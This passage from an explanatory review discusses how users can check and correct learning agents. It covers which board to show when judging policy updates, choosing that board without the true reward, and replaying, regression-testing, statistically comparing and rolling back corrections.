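They also had better agents. Their final policies averaged 9.77 over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. Both differences were significant, though even the larger one is less than the value of a green ball. The control group's score was low partly because its members couldn't reject anything. Solomon and colleagues report no significant advantage over the same-board group.

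The salient-contrast group was the only one in which people who handed over to the agent had significantly better agents than those who played themselves. This suggests the display helped people decide when to rely on the agent, as well as which updates to accept. On average, participants in every group still rated the agent as a worse player than themselves. The researchers had deliberately made its mistakes easy to spot.

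Satisfaction ratings were a poor guide to which display worked. They averaged 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the salient contrast and 4.61 for a random board, and the differences were not significant. When asked whether the display helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, participants rated the same board significantly higher than the other two. The same board did help them see this, but a designer who relied on this question would choose the display with which most of the harmful updates got through.

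### Choosing the board without the true score

The system found the most informative board by scoring both policies with the same reward that the researchers used to mark participants' answers. A deployed system doesn't have this reward. If it did, it could average the scores over all 18 boards and reject harmful updates without asking anyone. The study shows that the right board helps people judge, but not that a deployed system could find it. Participants also judged by a score they had been given, as in Peng and colleagues' study, rather than by their own preferences.

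Even with the true score, showing the user only the board with the largest difference can be misleading. Suppose the new policy is better by 1 point on 17 boards and worse by 9 on the 18th. It is better on average, by (17 − 9)/18 = 0.44 points, but the user sees only the board where it is worse. A user who wants to avoid rare large losses could reasonably reject the update, but that would be wrong by the study's standard.

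A system without the true score could look for disagreements between the policies, or use an estimate of the user's preferences. Suppose it has learned that red balls are worth −2 to the user, but wrongly believes that green balls are worth nothing. Ignoring the cost of steps, three boards might look like this:

| What the new policy does differently | Steps with a different action | Change by the user's reward | Change by the estimate |
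|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a red ball | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| Leaves three green balls | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| Takes an equally good route round a wall | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The system would show the user the second board if it chose by the true score, and the user would see the harm. It chooses the first board when it uses its estimate of the score, so the user sees only an improvement. The system proposed this policy because of an error about green balls, and the same error keeps it from showing the damage. If it chose by counting disagreements, it would show the third board, where the user learns nothing of interest.

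The ranking by last states in *I Don't Think So* would drop the third board, because the two routes meet again. But it can miss differences in what the policies prefer. Suppose a clip ends with the old policy next to a red ball and the new policy next to a blue one. Each policy rates its own position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5. The ratings for each position add up to 1.4, so the importance is 0. The ranking favours clips in which both policies agree that one of them ended up badly, but the user may care most about those in which they disagree.

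An estimate is safer if the system tracks its uncertainty. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2022), a robot infers a range of possible rewards from demonstrations and calculates, with high confidence, how much better its policy is than a baseline. For example, if a new policy gains at least 0.3 under 95 of 100 rewards sampled from that range, the robot can be about 95% confident of a gain of at least 0.3. In our example, a system unsure about green balls would detect that the second board might matter. But as with the policy bank, the system would miss a preference that wasn't in the range.

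The estimate may also be less reliable with real people's answers than simulations suggest. Brown and colleagues built short tests of whether an agent shares a person's values, using preferences inferred from comparisons of driving routes. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

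Since the two substitutes fail in different ways, a system could show one board chosen by each. Neither substitute can find a problem on a kind of board that isn't in the pool.

### A replay, a test elsewhere and a way back

After any correction, the user first needs to replay the case they complained about, with the old and new versions of the agent side by side. This shows whether the correction did what they asked.

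Replaying a failure is easy in a gridworld but harder with a language-model agent. According to *Chronicle* (2026), running such an agent again rarely reproduces the original failure, because the model's output varies and its tools may return different information. Chronicle records every exchange with the model and the tools. To test a fix, it runs the new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the recording. This works well for a fix in ordinary code, such as a block on payments. If the fix is a sentence added to the model's input, the model has to generate a new answer, and one good answer doesn't show that the fix will work every time.

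The user also needs to test the correction on other cases, including some that went well before. *GRASP* (2026) tests each proposed change to an agent's written skills on a mixture of past failures and past successes, and limits how many of the successes the change may turn into failures. In *SAGE* (2026), changes that passed a naive check made an agent fail 42.8% of the problems it could already solve on one benchmark. A stricter statistical check reduced this to zero.

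*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a calendar agent that had learned a rule for any request that mentioned "reschedule". The rule improved results on the cases it was meant for by 10.4%, but failed 3 of 16 tests designed to find its limits. A narrower version passed all 16, but its gain dropped to 7.6%. Even so, a rule that fails 17% of such tests would pass 16 in a row about one time in twenty.

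Robots need repeated runs, because the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a way to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Both policies do the task, each run gets a score r from 0 to 1, and the tester updates a running total X, which starts at 1:

X ← X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes X. The tester concludes that the new policy is better once X reaches 20, which keeps the risk of wrongly concluding this below 5%. The method adjusts ξ as results come in, but if ξ stayed at 0.5, X would grow by half each time the new policy succeeded completely and the old one failed completely, and eight such results in a row would take X past 20. When both succeed or both fail, X stays the same.

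In tests on real robots that gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, reaching a decision took 12 to 36 runs of each policy on four tasks. On a fifth, 50 runs weren't enough. Few people would do that many runs at home, so they need a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues assume that the new policy is no better until the results show otherwise, and a cautious user could likewise keep the old one. The calculation also requires typical runs. Boards chosen because the policies behave differently on them are good for finding faults but would distort the result.

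Finally, the user needs to be able to revert to the old version, even after the first tests. If a correction does harm on 2% of boards, a test on 18 random boards has about a 70% chance of missing it, so the user may discover the problem weeks later. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of core tasks and past failures after every major change, then accepting the change or rolling it back. A user could add each new complaint to this set to catch later corrections that bring back an old fault.

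Reverting a correction changes only what the agent does next. It can't unsend an email or repair a broken mug, so some corrections need testing before they take effect. The consultant with the Friday rule could have her system apply it to the last ten Fridays' emails and list those it would have stopped. Suppose she meant the rule for one client, but the system applied it to all of them. A list of 120 emails when she expected 30 would show her the mistake before the rule stopped any new emails.
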